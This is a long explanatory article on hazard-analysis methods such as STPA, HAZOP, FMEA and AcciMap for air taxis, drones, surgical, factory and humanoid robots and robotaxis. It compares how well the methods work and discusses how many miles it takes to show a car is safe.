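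The team could not have found the hardware scenario, because they assumed that the battery management system was safe and reliable and treated the aircraft as a black box. They also assumed a pilot on board, good visibility and no autonomous flight. Air traffic controllers, pilots, operators and manufacturers reviewed the analysis, but it was done only on paper. The team suggests more detailed control structures as future work.

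How an aircraft copes with failures also limits where it can fly. The CAA describes two categories of air taxi. An Enhanced air taxi must be able to continue to a safe landing after almost any failure. A Basic one may have to land immediately, so it must always have a safe landing area within reach and generally cannot fly over crowded places. Approving a route over a city centre for a Basic air taxi is an unsafe control action, even if nothing on the aircraft has failed.

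A drone's software may have to choose between hovering, landing and flying home. *Integrating Vision Systems and STPA for Robust Landing and Take-Off* (2024) applies STPA to a drone that uses cameras to land. It lists four losses: damage to the drone or its environment, lost reputation, lost opportunities for future tests, and lost test data. The list omits injury to people, which may be acceptable in a closed test area, but a delivery company would have to add it. An unsafe control action would then be to order an emergency landing when someone is below. This could happen if the software mistook a person lying on the grass for ground, dust from the rotors covered the camera, or managers had approved a route over a park using a survey made in winter.

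### Surgical robots

In robotic surgery, a surgeon sits at a console and controls instruments that robotic arms hold inside the patient. If the arms stop responding, the instruments stay where they are. The surgeon may find it hard to withdraw them safely because the console gives no sense of touch.

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer, Leveson and colleagues, 2015) examined 10,624 reports made to the US Food and Drug Administration between 2000 and 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Deaths and injuries together stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007 on. In 536 reports the robot had a system error. Surgical teams switched to another technique in 330 of these cases, restarted the robot in 231 and postponed the operation in 133, sometimes doing more than one.

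The figures allow a rough comparison between a robot that stops and a robot that acts by itself. Reporters classed 24 of the 536 system errors (4.5%) as injuries or deaths. In another 1,078 reports, instruments moved or switched on or off unintentionally, and 54 of these (5.0%) involved an injury or death. The proportions are similar, so engineers cannot treat stopping as harmless. Both are probably low because a surgical team is in the room to take over.

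These numbers are weak evidence of cause because the database contains suspected problems, many incidents go unreported, and manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports. The researchers treat their results as lower bounds. Broken parts were involved in almost half the reports, so older methods that look for component failures remain important for these machines. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found a similar pattern in more recent data on robot-assisted hip replacement, with hardware failures making up 304 of 546 events reported from 2017 to 2021.

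Newer totals for general surgery are harder to use. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* analysed 4,568 reports from 2013 to 2023 on the most widely used surgical robot, and classed 2,084 as involving harm. These must be only a selection of the reports, since Alemzadeh and colleagues counted more than 5,000 on surgical robots in 2013 alone. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a later review, still calls their study the most comprehensive.

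Several of the same researchers applied STPA to RAVEN II, an open-source robot for surgical research. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*, listed three hazards:

- The arms or instruments move to the wrong place, at the wrong speed or at the wrong time.
- They collide or come under unintended stress.
- The robot becomes unavailable or unresponsive during the operation.

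Because the list includes an unresponsive robot, applying the brakes can be an unsafe control action. In RAVEN II, the control software turns the surgeon's movements into motor commands, and a separate small computer controls the brakes. This computer stops the robot if it no longer receives a regular signal from the software. Braking is unsafe when the surgeon is operating and neither the surgeon nor the software has any reason to stop.

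The researchers produced one software cause by feeding the control software a false reading that the brake computer was already in an emergency stop. This made the software's process model wrong, so the software went into its own emergency stop and no longer sent the signal, which caused the brake computer to actually stop the robot.

A loose USB cable is a hardware cause with the same effect. Restarting the robot clears a passing fault, but the researchers found that a permanent fault keeps the robot in emergency stop however often someone restarts it. They compared this with a real pancreatic operation that used a different robot. Three and a half hours in, repeated errors left the surgeon unable to control the arms, and the team finished with open surgery.

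An organisational cause may lie in RAVEN II's development. The original specification required the brake computer to receive feedback from the motors and brakes, but the robot the researchers tested lacked this feedback. With it, the brake computer could have checked a missing signal against what the motors were doing. The paper doesn't explain the omission, so an investigator would need to ask who compared the finished robot with its specification and who accepted the difference.

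Unlike most of the analyses above, this one included tests on a real machine. The researchers inserted software faults in 2,146 experiments, with no patient involved. In most, the fault either had no visible effect or crashed the robot before the system had recorded what happened. Feeding the motors a constant false command made both arms jump and broke their cables, and repairing each cable took almost an hour. In seventeen scenarios, miscommunication between the software and hardware left the robot stopped, unresponsive or unable to start, and no safety mechanism dealt with the problem.

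In nine other scenarios, the software detected an excessive motor command and forced an emergency stop. The researchers counted this as a success, which it was on an empty bench. With an instrument next to an artery, the same stop would be better than a sudden jump, but it would also be the third hazard on their list. Engineers therefore need to analyse the emergency stop separately for each phase of an operation.

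*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses MammoBot, a prototype with two arms that hold a patient with little upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold the patient because of the radiation. If the arms lock, they may grip a patient who is in pain, and if they go limp, the patient may slump. The team therefore requires the robot to move to a set posture with low force and low stiffness after a fault or interruption, before anyone intervenes. The design also includes an emergency stop that disables the motors immediately. Disabled motors cannot move the arms to that posture, so the engineers still have to decide which faults should trigger which response.

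Stefanakos and colleagues found that many hazards came from people acting too early or misreading the robot's state, rather than from broken parts. They therefore required more than one confirmation to start a movement or an X-ray, but allowed either the patient or the radiographer to stop the robot alone. This asymmetry would have helped Waymo in Austin. The analysis used a modelled procedure and expert opinion, not experience with patients, and the researchers present their requirements as inputs to later testing.

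### Factory and warehouse robots

Factories traditionally kept people away from robots with fences, and a robot that stopped when someone opened the gate was safe. Robots increasingly share space with workers. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers robots in Part 1 and their applications in Part 2, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). The division makes sense because an arm that is harmless when it carries foam can be deadly when it carries a blade.

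One common protection is to slow or stop the robot as people approach. Suppose a worker walks toward an arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm's tool moves toward the worker at 1 metre per second. The sensors take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to stop. In those 0.5 seconds the worker covers 0.8 metres and the tool about 0.3, so the sensors must start reacting while the two are at least 1.1 metres apart. The stop is unnecessary if the worker was already slowing down.

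Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, attribute such stops to cautious assumptions, including that people walk at a constant speed. Their controller works on the same principle as the braking filter in the previous section, but also uses the person's measured acceleration. They tested two versions in simulation and on a real arm, and the better one kept the arm closer to its planned path while complying with the standard's guidelines on separation. However, an error in measuring the person's acceleration can now remove some of the margin that the cautious assumption provided.

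Another protection is to limit how hard the robot can hit someone. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 relates a robot's permitted speed to the force a body part can take. A simple model treats the body part as a spring of stiffness *k*. If the arm's effective mass is *m*₁ and the body part's is *m*₂, the mass that matters in the collision is *μ* = *m*₁*m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂). Setting the energy of the impact, *μv*²/2, equal to the energy stored in the spring at the maximum force, *F*²/2*k*, gives the highest permitted speed:

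*v* = *F*/√(*μk*)

For example, with illustrative figures of 10 kg for the arm, 40 kg for the torso, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a force limit of 280 newtons, the arm may move at up to about 0.63 metres per second. If it picks up a 10 kg part, the speed limit drops to about 0.48 metres per second, so a speed that is safe on the way to the part can be unsafe on the way back.

The formula applies to a brief knock, after which the person can move away. ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes this from lasting contact, as when an arm pins someone against a bench. Stopping the arm does not free the person, because an arm with its brakes on keeps pressing. The unsafe control action is the robot's controller holding the arm in place while someone is trapped. Again, the scenarios are invented.

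- **Software.** The program treats "stopped" as safe in every case and has no separate state for a stop with someone in contact.
- **Hardware.** The force sensor is in the wrist, and the elbow is pinning the worker, so the controller detects no contact.
- **Organisation.** Only maintenance staff know how to release the brakes by hand, and managers have scheduled none of them at night.

Older hazard analyses are likely to cover the sensor but could easily miss the night shift.

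The worker is also a controller. Suppose an arm pauses to wait for a part, and a worker who believes it has finished its cycle reaches in to clear a jam. When the part arrives, the arm moves. The worker's process model was wrong because nothing showed whether the arm had paused or finished. A light that shows the arm is about to move would correct that model, which a warning sign would not do. An interlock that prevents any restart while someone is within reach would protect the worker even if the model stayed wrong.

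Standards require analysts to consider workers' mistakes before people and robots start sharing a workplace, according to *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021). In practice, the paper reports, analysts rely mostly on expert reasoning, experience and simple tools such as checklists. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) lists STPA among the methods that researchers have adapted for robots. STPA prompts the analyst to ask what each worker believes, but it cannot guarantee that the control structure is complete. For example, if the diagram omits the cleaners who come in after the shift, the later steps will not add them.

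A fleet of mobile warehouse robots can be dangerous even when every robot is stopped in its safe state. If a control program stopped the whole fleet when a fire alarm sounded, some robots would block the aisles that people need to escape. The program should move robots out of the exit routes before stopping them, so the analyst needs to include the building's fire plan in the control structure.

### Humanoid robots

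A two-legged humanoid robot works as close to people as a factory arm does, but like an aircraft it needs continuous control. An ordinary emergency stop cuts power to the motors, so a humanoid 1.7 metres tall would fall and could strike anyone standing within about that distance. The unsafe control action is the safety controller cutting power while the robot is upright and a person is that close.

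The action could have a software cause if the programs that detect people and keep the robot balanced run separately, and the emergency stop uses data from neither. A hardware cause would be a knee motor that overheats and shuts down before the robot can kneel. An organisational cause would be that the company's safety engineers copied the emergency stop from a fixed arm, for which cutting the power was right.

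The requirements could include a controlled descent before the power goes off, enough battery reserve and joint cooling to complete the descent, and a rule that keeps people out of falling distance when the robot carries a load. None of these helps if the robot is already falling, so designers would also have to limit its weight or height, or pad it.

The applicable standard is also less clear for a humanoid than for a fixed arm. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal-care robots, but a company might sell the same humanoid to factories and households. *Physical AI* notes that the requirements for a kitchen robot depend on its intended use and identified hazards. By the same reasoning, a hazard analysis from a factory would not cover a home, where the robot could fall on a toddler.

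## Do these methods find more than older ones, and do analysts agree?

Analysts who applied STPA to air taxis listed 317 unsafe control actions, but a fault tree might have led to the same dangers, and a second team using STPA might have written a different list. A few studies have tested both possibilities. Most comparisons with older methods favour STPA, especially for software and for the way people work with automation, but the method's own developers ran many of them.

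Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, point out that earlier comparisons of STPA with methods such as FMEA came from people who had presented STPA or helped to develop it. In one of their two examples, STPA identified every cause in the fault trees used to certify a Japanese cargo spacecraft, and further causes in the software and in how the parts fitted together. In the other, STPA led to 19 safety requirements that were missing from both official analyses of a new air traffic procedure over oceans. The STPA analysis came after the other analyses in both cases, and people who re-examine a system with a reason to find something new are likely to do so whatever their method.

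### The fertiliser plant

Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP (hazard and operability study), the chemical industry's usual method. A HAZOP team goes through a plant and asks what would happen if conditions departed from the design, for example if a pipe had no flow.

The system in the study removes carbon dioxide in a fertiliser plant and has both automatic and human controls. An experienced HAZOP team analysed it before the plant started up, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The team produced 436 actions, mostly about interlocks, alarms, control actions and procedures. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because the team had not identified that the seal gas supply valve must close when another unit, the methanator, shuts down automatically.

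A separate team then applied STPA. Its members had more than a decade of experience with the method, knew nothing about the fire, and could use only information that existed before start-up. They found the cause and the right correction. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time, and knew the plant less well, although it could ask specific questions that its analysis raised.

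Both teams found physical problems such as a blocked valve. According to Leveson, HAZOP did not adequately cover missing or unsafe logic in the automatic controllers, or an automatic trip that fails in one case. It also missed conflicting commands, such as an operator opening a valve by hand just as the automation shuts down equipment downstream.

The result is impressive, but the design favours STPA because the researchers compared the methods on a plant where HAZOP was already known to have missed something. If the two methods were equally good, and a competent team using either had a 50% chance of noticing this flaw, a study set up this way would favour STPA half the time and never favour HAZOP. A second HAZOP team, as uninformed as the STPA team, would have helped show whether the method was weak or the first team was unlucky. The other gaps are harder to attribute to luck, because there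 were many of them and most concerned automation and the people working with it. But Leveson doesn't report how many recommendations the STPA team made, or how many were useless.

A developer of STPA probably helped write the study. Leveson's reference scrambles the names, but they appear to include John P. Thomas, who wrote the *STPA Handbook* with her. The teams may still have worked independently, as she says they did. Her own summary is cautious, since she says scientific comparison in the process industry is only beginning.

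She also criticizes the other published comparisons with HAZOP because the HAZOP teams are usually experts, the STPA teams are often new to the method and apply it badly, and the systems are often very simple. An experiment in which everyone is a beginner avoids the difference in experience.

### Twenty-one students and three methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 engineering and computing students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The groups wrote software safety requirements for a train-door controller, anti-lock brakes, and an aircraft system that warns pilots of a possible collision. Each group used fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA, each on a different system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis.

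| Average result | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes needed | 88 | 94 | 116 |

Students using STPA wrote more requirements than those using either of the other two methods, but they also took longer, and both differences were statistically significant. Compared with students using FMEA, they worked about 23% longer and wrote about 36% more requirements, so the extra time was fairly well spent. The students rated all three methods as about equally easy to understand and use, but considered STPA more applicable to software than FMEA.

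The 21 students worked in groups that each handed in one shared list, so each method's average comes from only three lists. The shares in the first row also add up to 100%, so either no two methods ever led to the same requirement or the researchers counted duplicates separately. The second is much more likely, as any method should lead a student to require that train doors stay shut while the train is moving. The first row therefore probably measures how much each group wrote rather than what proportion of the real dangers it found. Nobody checked the requirements against an expert's list.

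The second row partly avoids this problem, because repeating the same kind of requirement doesn't raise the score. But Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took their types from a NASA guidebook and from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which favors STPA. One of the people who piloted the experiment was a student in their research group who was developing software for STPA. None of this makes the result wrong. This is the only one of these experiments that randomly assigned people to groups, and the advantage it found for STPA is large compared with the variation between groups. But it is evidence about beginners working for two hours, and the researchers acknowledge that students may not represent professionals.

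### A car system on which FMEA did as well

Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a system that warns a driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One author had applied STPA to the system in an earlier study. Another, who had worked in industry for about 20 years, applied FMEA without looking at the earlier results. Both used the same documents, drawn from patents and published descriptions, and had no time limit. They estimated that the two analyses took about the same amount of time.

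STPA identified 22 hazards and FMEA identified 21. Both analysts found many software problems, despite the usual claim that older methods can't deal with software. STPA gave more detailed causes, particularly late or missing signals between components, while FMEA identified more hazards caused by component failures. Neither method revealed a human error, which the researchers attribute to people's small role in this system.

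That explanation is not entirely convincing. The driver receives the warning, decides whether to brake, and can take over while the car is braking by itself. In STPA the driver is a controller, so the analyst should have asked what the driver believes at each of these moments. Only FMEA found the failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which tied for its highest risk score. STPA is supposed to be good at finding such problems between people and automation. Leveson could reasonably reply that a more thorough STPA would have included it. The control diagram also stopped at the car and left out engineers and managers. But if STPA works only when experts use it, it is less useful to a company that has no experts yet.

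*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2022) also studied automatic emergency braking. It used a model from research on why people adopt new technology to judge how well each of the four methods suits autonomous vehicles, and discussed combining them. Such an assessment can help a company predict which method its engineers will use, but a popular method can still miss hazards.

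### Why counting hazards is a poor measure

The totals of 22 and 21 depend on how finely each analyst divided the problem. In three of the 22 hazards from STPA, the engine's torque stays too high because a signal to change gear, limit air and fuel, or switch off the engine does not arrive. Another analyst could have listed these as one hazard, that the engine keeps pushing while the car brakes, with three causes, reducing the total to 20 without losing any information. Leveson would list one system state as the hazard, such as the car being too close to an obstacle to stop in time, and treat the missing signals as unsafe control actions or their causes, so most of the 22 are not hazards in her terms.

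Even the number of matches is uncertain. Sulaman and colleagues report that STPA and FMEA found 13 hazards in common and that STPA alone found another nine. In their table, however, 11 STPA hazards have no counterpart in the FMEA. The counts differ because two STPA hazards each match two FMEA entries, so 11 STPA hazards correspond to 13 FMEA entries.

Counting hazards also gives them all equal weight. The HAZOP team at the fertiliser plant listed 436 actions but not the one that would have prevented the fire. A long list can even do harm if engineers spend their time on trivial entries. A more informative test would be whether a method found the dangers that later hurt someone or nearly did. The fertiliser study is valuable, despite its design, because it applied this test. Such a test is slow, because a well-run plant may go years without an accident.

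The overlap between two lists can give a rough idea of what both analysts missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Treating the two hazard lists as two catches gives an estimated total of 22 × 21 divided by the number of matches, which is 36 with 13 matches and 42 with 11. The two analysts listed 30 different hazards between them, so they may have missed six to twelve. The real number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find, and some are obvious to everybody. This supports the study's most practical conclusion, that the two methods complement each other.

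### Why Stanton preferred AcciMap to CAST

The most relevant comparison for accident analysis is *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019), which applied eight methods to the Tempe crash. Neville Stanton, an engineering psychologist at the University of Southampton, wrote it for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring charity that was choosing a method for police forces to use in a trial of road crash investigation. He recommended Rasmussen's AcciMap method.

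An AcciMap is a diagram with a row for each level of a system, from governments at the top to equipment and surroundings at the bottom. The analyst places each decision, event or condition in its row and draws arrows from causes to effects. In Stanton's diagram of the Tempe crash, California's permit requirement and competition to release the first driverless car lead to Uber's move to Arizona. Lower rows include Uber's decision to disable the Volvo safety system, eight-hour shifts with a single driver, and the television programme on the driver's phone.

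Stanton and his colleagues Paul Salmon and Guy Walker rated the eight methods. The table shows some of their ratings for four of them, including Hollnagel's FRAM, described below.

| Criterion | AcciMap | CAST | Fault tree analysis | FRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Time needed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Training needed | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
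| Complexity | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Reliance on subject experts | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Ease of tracing influences | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Evidence of reliability | Medium | Not applicable | High | Not applicable |
| Suitability for road crashes | High | High | Medium | Low |

CAST and AcciMap were the only methods rated as covering every level of the system, and both scored high on suitability for road crashes. AcciMap was preferred mainly because it is quicker, simpler and easier to learn. Those are good reasons to choose it when many police analysts with limited training will use the method on a large number of crashes, but they matter much less to a company with one serious accident and several months to study it.

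AcciMap also scored best on a list of seven principles of how accidents happen, covering all but the gradual drift from safe to unsafe operation. But both the principles and AcciMap come from Rasmussen's work, and Stanton remarks that the good score is perhaps no surprise.

An AcciMap can easily include influences that are not anyone's command, such as competition between companies. An analyst using CAST has to attach each of them to a controller, which can lead to strained results. For example, Stanton's CAST diagram includes, as a failure of control, that the police did not detect and arrest Herzberg for being under the influence of drugs. However, he lists among AcciMap's limitations that it highlights decisions and not the factors behind them. CAST focuses on why a decision seemed right to the person who made it, which a company needs to know if it wants to stop its managers from making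 the same decision again.

All eight analyses relied on preliminary facts. From these, Stanton concluded that the failures in the CAST analysis mainly involved control rather than feedback. The NTSB's full report, published later that year, revealed that Uber's managers rarely watched the video of their operators, a serious gap in feedback. He also assumed the road was unlit and suggested better lighting, but it had streetlights. The choice of method did not prevent these errors. Stanton expected that new details would not change the comparison of methods, which is probably true for ratings such as ease of use.

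The ratings are the judgement of three people who often work together, and the report doesn't include how much their ratings differed. Stanton helped create one of the eight methods, EAST-BL, which represents tasks, people and information as networks. There is little sign of favouritism, since EAST-BL did not rank first and the raters gave it low marks for practical impact and suitability for road crashes.

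### Are the results reliable and valid?

A method is reliable if different people, or the same person on different days, get similar results from it. It is valid if the results are correct. Reliability is easier to test, but two analysts can agree because both have overlooked the same thing.

AcciMap has no fixed categories of cause, so it leaves much to the analyst's judgement. Stanton thinks this may make it less reliable and recommends developing a classification scheme for it. Analysts using CAST have to look for the same few kinds of flaw in each control loop, which ought to help them agree, but Stanton's raters gave CAST no rating for evidence of reliability.

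Differences between analysts also complicate comparisons of hazard analysis methods. In the study by Sulaman and colleagues, the FMEA and STPA lists contained 30 different hazards between them, and 11 (37%) appeared on both. The study can't show how far two people using the same method would have agreed, so the differences between the lists could come entirely from the two people who did the work. A comparison needs at least two independent analysts for each method to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst.

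In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors and Ergonomics*, Hulme and colleagues (2022) tested analysts using STPA, EAST-BL and a third method called Net-HARMS. They measured reliability by checking whether the same people got the same results when they repeated an analysis, and validity by comparing the results with a reference analysis. Their scoring counts both the risks an analyst missed and the false alarms, which are listed risks that aren't in the reference, so listing more risks doesn't by itself improve the score. For example, if two analysts each find the same 20 of the reference's 40 risks, but one lists 50 risks in total and the other lists 25, the first has 30 false alarms and the second has 5.

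STPA identified the most risks. All three methods had weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant difference between them. Two of the researchers, Stanton and Salmon, had helped to develop the two rival methods. They are therefore unlikely to have designed the test to favour STPA, and the lack of a clear winner is easier to believe. A low validity score means only that an analyst disagreed with the experts who used the method to produce the reference analysis, and those experts could also be wrong.

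### Hollnagel's alternative

The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel disagrees with Leveson about what safety engineers should study. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), he uses "Safety-I" for the traditional view that safety means as few things as possible go wrong, and proposes "Safety-II", in which safety means as many things as possible go right. People at work constantly adjust to missing tools, lack of time and unclear instructions. These adjustments usually make things go well, but the same adjustments occasionally combine to cause an accident. Analysts who look only at accidents will therefore miss most of what keeps a system safe.

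Hollnagel's method for studying this is FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method). The analyst lists the functions a system carries out and describes each by its input, its output, the conditions it requires, its resources, its timing and what controls it. The analyst then asks how each function normally varies, and whether ordinary variations in several of them could add up to something dangerous. Stanton's FRAM analysis of the Tempe crash has 13 functions, such as classifying obstacles, warning the driver and checking the road for traffic. Seven of them did not go as expected. None of the 13 is carried out by Uber's managers or by Arizona. Stanton counts this as a limitation of FRAM, though an analyst could add a function such as "review the cabin video".

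Leveson and Hollnagel had edited a book on resilience engineering with David Woods in 2006, but Leveson criticised Hollnagel's Safety-II in her 2020 paper *Safety III*. She argued that Safety-I, as Hollnagel describes it, lumps together very different fields and isn't what has been practised by system safety engineers, who try to design hazards out before any accident happens. She also objected that Safety-II relies too much on operators to adapt to unexpected events, and argued that engineers should design systems so that operators seldom have to rescue them.

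The Uber crash partly supports each argument. Hollnagel is right that ordinary work can reveal things that accident records don't. The managers' crash record was reassuring, but if they had watched video of uneventful drives, they would have learned how operators behaved after weeks on the same route. STAMP does not discourage this, however. Watching those drives would count as feedback to a controller, and Leveson's leading indicators require engineers to check their assumptions before anything goes wrong.

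The adaptation that Hollnagel values is also dangerous when people misunderstand the system. Operators at the Moerdijk plant added heat because they thought the start-up was slow. A new machine also has no normal work to observe yet, so designers have to begin with hazards. FRAM seems most useful for existing workplaces where people's adjustments matter a great deal, such as an operating theatre about to receive a robot. However, raters in Stanton's table marked it as slow, complex and hard to learn.

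### Are the methods too slow and too subjective?

The evidence conflicts on whether STPA takes more time than older methods. Students needed more time for STPA, the two analysts of the collision system took about equally long, and the experts at the fertiliser plant needed less than half as much time as the HAZOP team. Leveson writes that comparisons in other industries have found STPA less expensive than standard techniques, particularly once people have training and experience, but she cites no figures. She also thinks its cost still needs to be compared with that of HAZOP.

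These results would be consistent if STPA were slow for beginners and quick for experts, but no study here followed the same people as they learned. A company adopting the method would also have to pay for the slow period first. Two hours of training were enough for the Stuttgart students to produce usable lists, but probably not enough for an analysis that extends to managers and regulators. Stanton's high rating for CAST's time isn't evidence about STPA, because investigating an accident and designing a system are different jobs.

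Analysing a system while it is still a concept brings savings, but this favours STPA only if the older methods can't be used at that stage. Leveson says the older methods need a fairly detailed model of the system. The fertiliser study doesn't test whether they can be used earlier, because both teams worked from a completed design.

Critics call these methods subjective because the result depends on who draws the control structure and which scenarios occur to them, and the test scores support this. Defenders usually reply that every method has the same problem, and Sulaman and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that two risk analysts who start from the same information are unlikely to reach the same results. Every method does have this problem, but some may be worse than others. Stanton's raters gave fault tree analysis a "high" for evidence of reliability and gave no systems method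 more than "medium".

One way to increase agreement is to give analysts fixed categories. HFACS, for example, sorts human and organisational errors into a ready-made list, which makes analyses easier to compare, but Stanton warns that such lists can confine analysts to certain types of failure. Thomas's context tables and sentence patterns for STPA are a compromise, because they fix the questions and leave the answers open. Two analysts may still choose different variables, but a reviewer can see which ones each of them chose and argue about any that are missing.

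Disagreement is also a reason to use more than one analyst. If two people each list 20 causes and have 11 in common, the second person adds nine, but if they have 16 in common, the second adds only four. A company can have two people analyse a small part of the system separately before it plans the rest. If their lists differ greatly, it should use two analysts throughout. If they hardly differ, one analyst and a reviewer may be enough.

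## Can the analysis show that a vehicle or robot is safe enough?

An STPA produces a list of requirements and the scenarios behind them, but it does not give the probability that someone will be hurt. For the invented robotaxi, the analysis showed that a dirty sensor, a tracking flaw and late brakes could together kill a pedestrian, but not how likely this was. Somebody at the company still has to decide whether the car may carry passengers.

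### Why Leveson distrusts the numbers

Risk is usually defined as the likelihood of failures combined with the harm they would do. Leveson instead defines it by how well a system's controls can enforce the safety constraints. An engineer using her definition judges risk by checking whether the control structure makes someone responsible for each constraint and lets them act on it and find out if it stops holding.

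This definition follows from her view of accidents. Past records give no rate for a wrong requirement in new software, or for a manager's decision to remove the second operator next year. Analysts who need a total must guess these figures or leave them out, as AECL's analysts did for the Therac-25.

Leveson also objects that the numbers usually come after engineers have made most of the design decisions. A new requirement at that stage can make the project fail, and changes to a finished design are likely to introduce other problems. The pressure not to find anything serious becomes so strong that assurance turns into a formality.

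Her example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with all 14 people on board. Its operators had a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared it had focused on showing the aircraft was safe instead of looking for what might make it unsafe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict that the document was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

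The Nimrod case is better evidence against assessing safety after an aircraft is built than against using probabilities. A team that ran an STPA on a finished aircraft, under a contract to show that it was safe, would also be tempted to conclude that it was.

### The case for numbers

People who decide on a release have to compare the machine with something, and a list of scenarios doesn't provide a comparison. Some scenarios always remain unresolved, so a company that waited to resolve them all would never release anything, and people would go on dying in crashes that its cars might have avoided. Waymo cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo benefits from this conclusion, and the argument assumes that somebody already knows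 the cars are slightly safer.

Others also need numbers. Insurers, for example, can't set premiums from a control diagram alone. Chen and colleagues, who worked on the air-taxi analysis, write that stakeholders increasingly demand evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Leveson's definition doesn't remove this need entirely. An engineer who calls a control strong enough has made an unwritten judgement about how often it will fail. Writing down even a poor estimate gives critics something to check.

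### How many miles would settle it?

Deaths per mile is the most obvious safety measure for a car. The American rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). A company might want to show that its cars' rate is no higher than 1.09, just below that range.

If deaths occur independently at a rate of *λ* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is *e*^(−*λn*). For 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than *λ*, the cars must drive so far that a fleet with exactly that rate would have had only a 5% chance of getting there without a death:

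*e*^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3.0/*λ*

With *λ* = 1.09 per 100 million miles, *n* is about 275 million miles. One death raises the distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Proving that the cars are better than human drivers can take many more miles. If their true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, they would need roughly 5 or 6 billion miles for an even chance of showing any improvement at this level of confidence.

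Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the required distance. This does not complete the proof, because Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on them. Human drivers' rate of fatal crashes on the streets Waymo serves may also differ from the national rate, and the total combines miles driven with many software releases.

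The calculation assumes that the same driver covers all the miles. Waymo had reached 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so it was adding roughly 100 million every six months. At that pace, a software release that stays in service for three months collects about 50 million miles. That many miles without a death would show only that the release's death rate is below 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate.

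People disagree about whether a new release restarts the count. Waymo pools data from its releases, pointing out that researchers do the same when they study automatic emergency braking from several manufacturers, and that small portions of data give uncertain results. Pooling is a reasonable way to find out whether robotaxis have been safer so far, but it can't show that the next release will be, as the school-bus flaw in Waymo's August 2025 update demonstrated. Waymo treats that as a separate question and relies on checks before each release to answer it.

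Engineers can use STPA to trace which safety constraints an update affects, so the mileage count may not have to restart from zero. Miles driven before the update still count fully if only the cabin lights changed, but they count for much less if prediction changed, and no formula determines how much less.

Other robots have even less operating data than self-driving cars. A regulator might ask for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, a figure used in airliner certification. A fleet of 1,000 air taxis, each flying eight hours a day, would have to fly for about a thousand years without such a failure to show that it meets this standard. The evidence for a new aircraft therefore has to come from analysis and tests of its parts.

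### What the robotaxi crash records show

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so comparing injury crashes takes fewer miles than comparing fatal ones. Waymo publishes its own comparisons, using crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint as of July 2026, is the main independent study. Its authors work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims.

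| Comparison | Driverless miles | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82% fewer with any injury, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |

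Waymo's first figure means about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected from its human benchmark. The benchmark uses crashes from the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. It includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison is with current traffic rather than a careful driver. Newer cars explain little of the difference in claims, since the reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with human drivers in the latest models.

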